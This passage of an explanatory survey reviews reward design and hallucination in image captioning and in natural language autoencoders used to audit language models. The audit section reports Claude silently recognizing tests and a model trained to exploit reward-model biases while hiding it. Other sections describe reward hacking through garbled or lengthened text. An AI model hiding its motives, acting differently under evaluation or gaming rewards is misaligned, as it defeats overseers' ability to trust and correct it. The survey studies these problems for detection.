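(The published table gives the last two columns the opposite labels, but the counts make sense only this way round: 1,255 invented objects at 8.4% implies about one and a half objects per caption.)

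Short training removed 18% of the invented objects without lowering CIDEr. Objects that captioners often invent, such as benches and dining tables, appear in many other photographs, so mentioning them would tend to mislead the retriever, like the person in the toy case. With longer training, the number of invented objects rose again but stayed below its starting level, and CIDEr dropped sharply.

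The drop in CIDEr is hard to interpret. Gaur and colleagues treat it as a loss of faithfulness, meaning closeness to the reference captions. Dessì and colleagues had argued that moving away from the references is desirable, and some examples support that view. "A woman serving a hot dog to a man" scored lower than a less informative caption about a couple of people in front of a food truck. But in other examples, the low-scoring captions contained attributes that the image didn't support. CHAIR doesn't count such errors, so they don't appear in the table. The case that self-retrieval damages captions therefore rests mainly on CIDEr and selected examples, while short training reduced the count of invented objects.

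Letting the reward adjust the image encoder as well had a clearer drawback. The captions became better at identifying images, but the model more often attached an attribute to the wrong object. In one case, it called a train red when the red object was a forklift. Gaur and colleagues suggest that retrieval treats a caption as a bag of words, so "red", "forklift" and "train" help to find the picture in any combination. CIDEr fell from 108.2 to 97.2 when they adjusted only the image encoder. To test whether more specific captions alone explained the drop, they trained the basic version until it identified images equally well, and its CIDEr was still 104.

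Random distractors also make the task easy, since mentioning a giraffe is usually enough to identify a photo of one. The researchers built a harder test, TrueMatch, from sets of very similar images. On sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time, basic self-retrieval raised the success rate only from 50.8% to 53.3%.

Their remedy starts with better captions for the model to imitate. A language model merged the five human captions for each image and added details from a machine-written description, keeping the human version wherever the two disagreed. In a check of 60 images, 12 of the machine-written descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 7 of the merged captions. The researchers then trained with sets of similar images that grew larger over time. On sets of three from TrueMatch, success rose to 65.2%, and CIDEr, now measured against the merged captions,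 was slightly higher than after basic self-retrieval (29.7 against 27.8). With similar images but no gradual increase in set size, CIDEr fell. When the model started from ordinary MSCOCO captions, the same gradual training cut CIDEr from 108.2 to 84.2. The starting point may have mattered so much because a model that already writes detailed captions has true details to choose from when it is rewarded for being distinctive. But the researchers counted invented objects only for the basic version, so the evidence that the remedy keeps captions accurate is again their similarity to other captions.

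### Scoring the match between caption and image

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, did without distractors and rewarded the CLIP similarity itself:

CLIP-S(image, caption) = 2.5 · max( cos(image vector, caption vector), 0 )

Under this reward, the frisbee caption from the toy case would score 1.5 and the plain one 2, because the other photographs no longer affect the score. However, the reward is only as reliable as CLIP, and training soon produced text that gets high CLIP scores but that people can barely read.

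| Reward | CIDEr | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S plus grammar score | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| Human captions, for comparison | – | 29.5% |

Training on CIDEr made captions slightly worse at identifying their images. Training on CLIP-S doubled the success rate, raising it well above that of human-written captions. The test also used a CLIP model, so it probably misses some of the same flaws as the reward. The CLIP-S model's caption for a view of an airport included the words "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP wasn't trained to write, and a string of relevant words can match an image as well as a sentence does.

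Cho and colleagues trained a small network to tell reference captions from copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled. They added its estimate of whether a caption is grammatical to the reward. The airport caption then read "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". This is readable and includes the rain, which the CIDEr-trained model had left out, but it wrongly puts the airplanes on the terminal. People preferred the new captions in 51% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model's in 31%, and the rest were ties.

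None of this measures hallucination. The closest is a test in which annotators listed the objects, backgrounds and relations in 1,000 images, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the annotators' words that a caption contained. Replacing the CIDEr reward with CLIP-S raised recall from 13.1% to 20.8% for background words and from 23.1% to 26.4% for object words. But recall doesn't fall when a caption adds something false.

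*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) explains the garbled text more fully. CLIP matches kinds of object to images well but is largely insensitive to word order and grammar. Within a few training steps, the captioning model learned to raise its score by adding relevant words, whether or not they fit the sentence. In one setup, captions contained an average of 11.2 repeated words after CLIP-S training, compared with 1.4 after CIDEr training, and the CLIP-S captions had a CIDEr score of 1.1. A related reward, from a version of CLIP adjusted on cleaner data, produced milder errors such as "in the living room area area".

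Their remedy, Self-Cap, trains the scorer on these failures. They collected captions from models that CLIP-type rewards had already degraded, trained CLIP to score them below human captions for the same images, and then trained a new captioning model on the corrected score. Repeated words fell to 2.6 per caption and CIDEr rose to 81.4, while the captions still identified their images far more often than those of a CIDEr-trained model (47.1% against 25.7%). Bad captions made by repeating, dropping or swapping words at random worked much less well, giving a CIDEr of only 41.2. The scorer evidently needs training on the errors that its own reward encourages. Moratelli and colleagues measured repetition and similarity to reference captions, but not invented objects. A fluent caption that calls a lid a frisbee would be a different kind of error.

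### Searching for similar images

*Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as information loss, where a caption omits or distorts part of what the image contains. In a test with pet photographs, a language model using Qwen3-VL-8B's captions could always tell whether the animal was a cat or a dog, but could name the breed only 41% of the time.

Their reward uses the caption to search a large collection of images that already have descriptions. The search compares text with text and returns the five closest matches. The reward then adds two scores based on the images that belong to those matches:

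GRC = ‖ average of the five image vectors ‖

QIR = Σ (½)^(r−1) · cos(source image, r-th image found)

Each image vector has length 1, so GRC is 1 if the five vectors are identical and lower if they point in different directions. Jia and colleagues treat it as a measure of detail, reasoning that "a dog" retrieves many kinds of pictures and "a wet brown spaniel on a pier" a more uniform set. QIR measures how closely the retrieved images resemble the source, giving the most weight to the best match. GRC doesn't depend on the source image, so a detailed description of the wrong dog could score well on it, and the reward relies on QIR for accuracy. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, QIR alone improved the combined score for objects by 11.0 points, while GRC alone improved it by only 3.6.

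The full reward made captions much more complete. On 500 detailed photographs, the share of objects in the reference descriptions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions covered rose from 55.0% to 67.0%, and accuracy on questions about relations between objects rose from 24.4% to 34.7%. But precision, the share of objects mentioned in the captions that also appear in the references, fell from 84.6% to 79.3%. Some of the objects missing from the references may be in the photographs, because even a detailed description leaves things out. Still, precision fell on both test sets for four of the six models and rose on both for the other two.

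Jia and colleagues attribute the decline to the use of a single score for the whole caption, which lets gains on attributes and relations outweigh errors about objects. A caption that mentions more has more chances to be wrong. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that asking models for more detailed captions can increase hallucination, and that recent tests of detailed captioning therefore weigh precision against coverage.

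The same group then compared this image-search reward with CLIP similarity and with a reward for mentioning listed keywords in *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026). CLIP similarity was usually the weakest. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MSCOCO images, it raised the object F1 score from 65.4 to 68.3, while the keyword and image-search rewards each raised it to about 77.5. F1 combines precision and recall, so it can rise even as a model invents more objects.

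### Redrawing the image

Another way to test a caption is to have an image generator draw what it describes. If the caption mentions a surfboard that isn't in the original image, the drawing will probably contain one, and comparing the two images can reveal the error. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, turned this test into a reward called ESREAL, which needs no reference captions.

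The captioning model writes a long description, and the generator draws it four times to even out chance differences. An object detector matches phrases from the caption to regions of the drawing, then looks for the same phrases in the original image. If it finds a surfboard in the drawing but not in the original, the word "surfboard" gets a penalty of −1. If it finds the object in both, CLIP compares the two regions, and the penalty for wrong attributes is larger when they look less alike. For words such as "left" and "right", the program compares the direction from one object to the other in the two images.

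A model could avoid all these penalties by saying very little. The reward therefore includes the overall similarity of the drawing to the original, added at the end of the caption. The total for each word is

α · (object + attribute + position penalties) + (1 − α) · (overall similarity, last word only) − KL penalty

where α sets the balance between the penalties and the overall similarity. The penalties apply to the offending words themselves, so an invented bench has a cost of its own, unlike in CIDEr training. Kim and colleagues report that this worked better than one score for the whole caption.

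They trained three models on photographs alone and measured invented objects with CHAIR.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 64% → 43% | 18% → 12% | 45% → 42% |
| InstructBLIP | 48% → 35% | 16% → 12% | 36% → 34% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 67% → 62% | 20% → 18% | 44% → 44% |

These are the largest reductions that any of the four kinds of reward produced, at least for the first two models. In Kim and colleagues' figures, coverage of real objects fell slightly for two models and didn't change for the third, although they write that it improved. Saying less can't explain most of the effect, because if LLaVA had dropped objects at random, the invented share of the objects it kept would have stayed near 18%. A separate measure, which breaks captions into individual facts and checks them against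 the image, improved clearly for LLaVA and InstructBLIP but hardly at all for mPLUG-Owl2.

Redrawing is only part of the reason for the improvement. The penalty for an invented object depends on whether a detector can find that object in the original photograph, and the drawing mainly helps to establish which words refer to something visible. This is close to checking the caption's claims directly. Errors in the tools can still let invented objects go unpenalized. The image generator may leave out a false object, so that the word for it is never checked, or the detector may mistake a red lid for a frisbee named in the caption.

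### Answering questions from the caption alone

A caption that contains the important facts about an image should let someone who can't see the image answer questions about it. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to improve models that reason about images. The model first plans where to look, then writes a caption, reasons and answers. A separate language model receives only the question and the caption, and the caption earns a reward only if that model answers correctly. Rewarding only the final answer, as in the geometry experiment with blank diagrams, doesn't require the description to contain the facts needed to answer the question.

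The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in an image, and on VideoHallucer, a similar benchmark for video. They started with the version that used all their methods and removed first the caption reward, then the caption itself.

| Version | POPE | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 |
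| Full method without the caption | 85.2 | 47.6 |
| Full method with the caption but no caption reward | 86.6 | 48.6 |
| Full method | 88.7 | 50.8 |

Ordinary reward training made the model worse on both tests. The caption reward accounts for about two points of the improvement on each, and much of the rest comes from other changes, including the choice of training examples. Both tests score answers to questions, and a model that correctly answers that there is no frisbee in an image may still mention one in a caption.

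A false caption can also earn the reward in several ways under this design. The captioning model reads the question before it writes, so it could put the answer in the caption without describing the image. The text-only model may guess correctly from general knowledge, for instance that a kitchen has a sink. A false detail also doesn't reduce the reward if the question is about something else. For the photograph with the lid, the frisbee caption would earn the full reward if the question were "How many dogs are there?" but not if it were "Is there a frisbee?"

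## Rewarding text from which an activation can be rebuilt

The ESREAL reward tested a caption by having an image generator redraw the picture from it. Activations can be tested in a similar way. One model describes the activation in words, a second model rebuilds it from the words alone, and the reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its explanations have helped researchers find real problems in Claude, Anthropic's language model, but most of the specific details in them are false. Training on this reward did not make false statements rarer, and in small open models they became more common.

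### The two models

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The code is usually a list of numbers that means nothing to a person, but in an NLA it is English text of up to about 500 tokens.

The verbalizer, which writes the explanation, is a complete copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the activation and an instruction to describe it. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. It processes the explanation, and a simple learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original one. The reconstructor doesn't receive the text that the target was processing, so its information about a particular activation has to come from the explanation.

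Plain copies don't work at first, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, which trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages that broke off at a random point and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the point where the passage broke off, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary.

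The model that wrote the summaries could read the passage, while the verbalizer gets only one vector. In one example, a passage about a purge at the Korean court breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". The summary gives the date of the arrests, quotes two lines and adds that the title had appeared twice before. A single activation may well not contain all of that. A verbalizer that imitates such summaries learns to include dates and quotations whether or not it can get them right. Ji and colleagues explain much of the hallucination in generated text this way.

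### The reward

After the warm start, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and each one earns the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z the explanation and ĥ(z) the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters. If the rebuilt vector also has length 1, the reward equals 2·cos − 2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. An explanation that leads to a cosine of 0.8 earns −0.4 and one that leads to 0.7 earns −0.6, so the update makes the first more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new explanations, so the two models adapt to each other.

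The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If that average distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reward training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

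In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE rose, much as captions did under the CLIP-S reward. The warm start and a KL penalty mostly prevented this, although writing quality still declined steadily during training. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

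### Uses in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any obvious hint of it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

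An explanation is harder to confirm when it concerns something like a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. 16% of the time, explanations showed signs that Claude recognized the test, though Claude never said so. On real conversations the figure was below 1%. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the figure, as one would expect if it measured suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an internal state tracking artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The tests show that some internal state differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but not whether that state is a belief.

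The researchers avoided this difficulty by planting a secret in a model, so that they knew the answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then gave it to automated auditors. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

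Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing an explanation could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation predicted a rhyme on "rabbit", and Claude did go on to end the couplet with that word. The researchers then edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version, took the difference Δ between the two, and added it to the model's activation at that point:

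h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the words about the rhyme correspond to something that influences the output. It isn't evidence for the rest of the explanation, which included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. And a vector built from text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much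 more common, even though the edit didn't include the word "odd" or any particular number. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Claude's public interface.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that the text depends systematically on the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Between 80% and 87% of the explanations contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. Even when the activation of "woman" alone never produced "queen", the combination produced it in 77% to 82% of explanations.

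### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims in explanations of Opus 4.6's activations against the text that Opus was reading. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text, as in the earlier example of the dynasty and its king. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and seek other evidence before relying on a finding.

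To see how much each claim contributed to the reward, they deleted claims one at a time and rebuilt the activation from the remaining text. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is a poor test of whether that claim is true. Still, if true claims contribute more to the reward on average, one might expect training to favor them.

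The false details look more valuable in a different test. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. A judge model found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the text. The author rewrote 400 explanations in two ways, replacing either these specifics or the themes and style, and measured how much each change reduced FVE.

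| Part of the explanation replaced | FVE lost, author's NLA | FVE lost, Anthropic's released NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | 0.219 | 0.394 |
| Themes and style | 0.072 | 0.103 |

The author concludes that the reconstructor relies on the false specifics. The result is compatible with the deletion test, because replacing a name adds misleading information as well as removing the original. In one sample, changing "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" and the town of Redmond to Austin made reconstruction worse by 0.89. That swap removed the topic of maps along with the name, so part of a specific's apparent value is the value of the theme it implies. The swap also replaced true and false specifics together, and the roughly 10% that were true may account for much of the loss. The test does establish that reconstruction depends heavily on the kind of detail that is most often wrong.

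### Confabulation during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the deletion test had given reason to expect a decline. In later experiments on smaller models, the rate rose.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and had another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge the explanations every 100 updates. One judgment compared each claim with the source text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Another, made without the source text, counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences and contradictions. The researchers combined the two in a confabulation index:

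I(t) = ½ · [ R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0) ]

where R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Half of the index measures bad writing, and that half probably accounts for most of the increase. Late in training, explanations averaged 0.7 to 1.0 more writing defects than after the warm start, so the number roughly doubled or more than doubled. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, a relative increase of about a sixth at most. Also, anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with FVE, whether or not better reconstruction causes it. Lek and colleagues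 leave open whether the index has to rise with FVE.

One of their examples shows both faults at once. The source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation is right that the passage is about someone's real name, but the names it gives are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment that varied the warm start of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. With ordinary summaries, reward training brought FVE to 0.70, while the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausible, with credit for partly correct ones, fell from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers then repeated the training with summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. This NLA reached nearly the same FVE, 0.68, but its share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to only 0.7%, about a tenth of the first NLA's share. The false summaries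 usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction.

| Evidence | Models described | Measure | Change during reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | False claims about the text | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Contradicted or unsupported claims | Up, by at most 11 points |
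| Warm-start experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | Plausible claims, with partial credit | Down from 21% to 7.6% |

Model size is one possible reason for the disagreement. When Lek and colleagues applied a single judge to the NLAs Anthropic released, 92.6% of claims were contradicted or unsupported for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The judges and their standards also differed. DeepSeek counted a claim against the explanation if the text failed to support it, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 skipped claims whose truth it couldn't determine. There is no disagreement about writing quality, which declined for the Claude models too.

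For small open models, the evidence suggests that confabulation rises, though probably modestly if Lek and colleagues' figures are typical. The standard recipe never made explanations appreciably more truthful. A higher FVE also doesn't mean that one NLA is more truthful than another. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of about 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the small Qwen NLA, yet a much larger share of the Opus NLA's claims proved true.

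Explanations did become more informative. Lek and colleagues had a judge answer questions about a text using only its explanation, and then using only the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. For example, if one text was about Alice lending Bob a book and the other about Bob lending Alice one, the question might be who lent the book. The gap in the judge's accuracy between the two conditions grew considerably during training. Much of this growth came from the judge doing worse with the wrong explanation, which at least means that explanations of similar texts had become easier to tell apart.

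### Audit scores that fall with longer training

An auditor might accept some false details if the explanations kept getting more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with NLAs for Qwen3-8B, partly on knowledge that the model has but doesn't report well when asked. For example, Qwen was better at guessing the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author, from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried.

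In other tests, Qwen answered math problems without writing out any steps, and the researchers checked whether the explanation named a plausible method. They also tested the NLA on activations to which they had added a concept, and on activations from models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret.

The scores cover 500 rounds of reward training and are averaged over twelve runs with four versions of the recipe. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, detection of secret words and added concepts kept improving for most of the training. Scores for identifying a blogger's age, and whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, barely changed. Scores for identifying a book's period and the method of solving a math problem declined, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving.

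Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstruction displaces information that is less useful. An explanation has limited space, and the model's method of solving a problem may take up only a small part of an activation. Copying the end of the text might therefore earn a higher reward than describing the method, while telling the auditor nothing new.

One of their variants, whose verbalizer received the activations of twelve consecutive tokens, copied heavily. Its explanations shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the variant reached about 0.8, so most of its score was available without describing anything. However, the copying didn't noticeably hurt the variant's results on the other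 tests, so it was more a warning sign than a demonstrated failure. Their improved recipe also rewarded claims that a judge had checked, but only in the last 50 rounds.

### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues identify a gap in the reward itself, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Several activations may fit the same explanation, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer. Its best choice is the direction of their average, and the lowest expected error is

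2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit explanation z. Only the average counts, so an explanation that rules out some possibilities without changing the average earns nothing for it.

In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that calls it horizontal rules out half the possibilities. But the average of the remaining two is still zero, because right and left cancel. The last two rows of the table extend the example.

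| Explanation | Directions that remain | Length of their average | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | 1 | 0 |

If an activation can point left, right, up or down, "horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, since each leaves two of the four directions, but only "right or up" reduces the error. Suppose that approval and disapproval pointed in opposite directions in a model. A verbalizer would then get no reward for reporting that the text expressed a strong opinion unless it also reported which opinion. If it was unsure which, it could guess without lowering its expected reward.

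Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second source of information. It receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a·h + b·ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, and it has to estimate the noise. Suppose the activation points right and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. If the explanation is "horizontal", up is no longer possible and the estimate moves to the right. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

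R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise, E is the average over random draws of ε, and λ = log(a²/b²), which runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). Explanations make the most difference at intermediate values of λ, because the noisy copy is useless at the low end and already reveals the activation at the high end. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, or 0.69, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

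Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLA on the same three models and compared it with their reruns of the original recipe.

| Model | Contradicted or unsupported claims, original → Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
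| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The explanations were about as informative as before and clearly less confabulated. Predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. The advantage came mostly from avoiding the usual rise in unsupported claims, whose share stayed close to its level after the warm start or fell somewhat below it. Well over half of the claims still lacked support.

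It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from closing the gap in the reward, because Flow-NLA differs from the original in other respects, including how the reconstructor starts and scoring with a slowly changing average of the reconstructor's weights. The four-direction argument concerns how much information an explanation carries, not whether its claims are true. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported claim can still earn a reward if it helps the reconstructor remove the noise.

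### Compared with the rewards for captions

Unlike CIDEr, the reconstruction reward is grounded in the activation itself, but it didn't reduce confabulation. Both rewards score the text as a whole, so false details get credit too, and both let a model gain by guessing.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how guessing can increase the expected reward. Suppose an activation for the name "Mike" consists of two perpendicular parts, one of length 0.8 that all men's names share and one of length 0.6 that belongs to Mike alone. If the explanation mentions only "a man's name", the reconstructor can recover the shared direction, which gives a cosine of 0.8 and a reward of −0.4. The correct name gives a reward of 0. A wrong name, such as "James", gets the shared part right and the other part wrong, which gives a cosine of 0.64 and a reward of −0.72. Guessing a name therefore has a higher expected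 reward than writing "a man's name" if the chance of being right is above about 44%, close to the 46% in the CIDEr example.

But the reconstructor keeps learning. If the names are usually wrong, it will learn to treat "James" as a sign of some man's name and rebuild little more than what those names have in common. The wrong name then scores about −0.4, the same as the vaguer but accurate wording, so the reward no longer discourages it. With CIDEr, an invented object always lowers the score a little because it takes up space in the caption, and the reference captions don't change in response to the model's mistakes.

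Self-retrieval is the closer parallel. In the beach example, "frisbee" helped to pick out the photograph because the red lid looked like one, and "James" helps to pick out an activation because James resembles Mike. Šekrst and Geld point out that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, and a false description can identify one. They interpret the deletion test the same way. Related false claims contributed more to the reward than unrelated ones, but neither would contribute anything if the reward measured truth. True claims contribute more than false ones because they are usually the closest to the subject.

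A true description can also identify an activation without explaining it. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". Šekrst and Geld compare two descriptions of that activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only Texas. But only the first gives any idea of how the model got from the question to the answer.

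Self-retrieval nevertheless reduced the number of invented objects, while reconstruction failed to reduce confabulation. One likely reason is that Gaur and colleagues used a fixed retriever. If an invented person led it to the wrong photograph, training could not change that. The reconstructor, however, learns what words stand for partly from the verbalizer's own explanations, and the NLA that started from false summaries is the extreme case of this.

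Longer training made some results worse with both rewards. Longer self-retrieval training brought back some of the invented objects that short training had removed. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the scores for math methods and historical periods were also better after a short run than after a long one. Their training reward was still rising, so they couldn't use it to decide when to stop. They noticed the lower scores only because they had chosen tests whose answers they already knew.

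## Rewarding what a judge approves, and what the judge can see

Unlike CIDEr and reconstruction scores, preference training relies on a judge's opinion of the text. The judge, a person or a model, compares two texts, and the describing model learns to write more like the one chosen. Most chatbots, including those that describe images, are trained this way. Whether this reduces hallucination depends on whether the judge can check the text against its source and actually does so.

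### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training starts with pairs of whole answers to the same request and a record of which one the judge picked. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score by minimizing

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two captions score 3 and 1, the prediction is an 88% chance that the judge would pick the first. After this stage the reward model can score any number of new captions, and the describing model trains to raise those scores, usually with a KL penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. It adjusts the describing model directly, so that chosen answers gain probability relative to rejected ones.

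The record of a comparison doesn't include the judge's reason. Suppose a judge who can't see the photograph of the dog and the red lid has to choose between "A dog on a beach" and "A wet spaniel chasing a red frisbee along a beach at dusk". The longer caption reads as if its writer had looked closely, and nothing in the text suggests it's wrong. If judges keep choosing captions like that, the reward model learns to score detail highly. It probably also learns to score caution poorly, since "possibly a frisbee" looks weaker than "a red frisbee" to anyone who can't check.

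### Longer answers, the same hallucinations

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied preference training to LLaVA, an early open chatbot for images. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers for about $3,000 in total. The researchers asked them to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any.

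The crowdworkers and the reward model both had the image. But the reward model started out as a copy of the chatbot, with the same weakness at relating text to pictures, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. In training, the chatbot raised its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. In response, the researchers gave the reward model written facts about the image, such as the five MSCOCO reference captions. If an answer mentions a frisbee and none of the five captions does, the reward model can use that mismatch to lower the score.

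| Training of the smaller LLaVA model | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Preference training | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Preference training with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Higher is better on both tests. Ordinary preference training made the answers look much better but did not change the hallucination score. Giving the judge the facts helped somewhat, although this may not explain all of the improvement, because that version of the training also penalized long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers.

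Even with the facts, the trained model could claim more than the picture showed. Asked where a photograph was taken, the original LLaVA wrote only that it was at an airport. The preference-trained version named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cited a large sign. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. But the slogan they quote from the picture, "Welcome to Houston, Texas", doesn't identify the airport, because Houston has two large ones.

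### Correcting the passage instead of picking a winner

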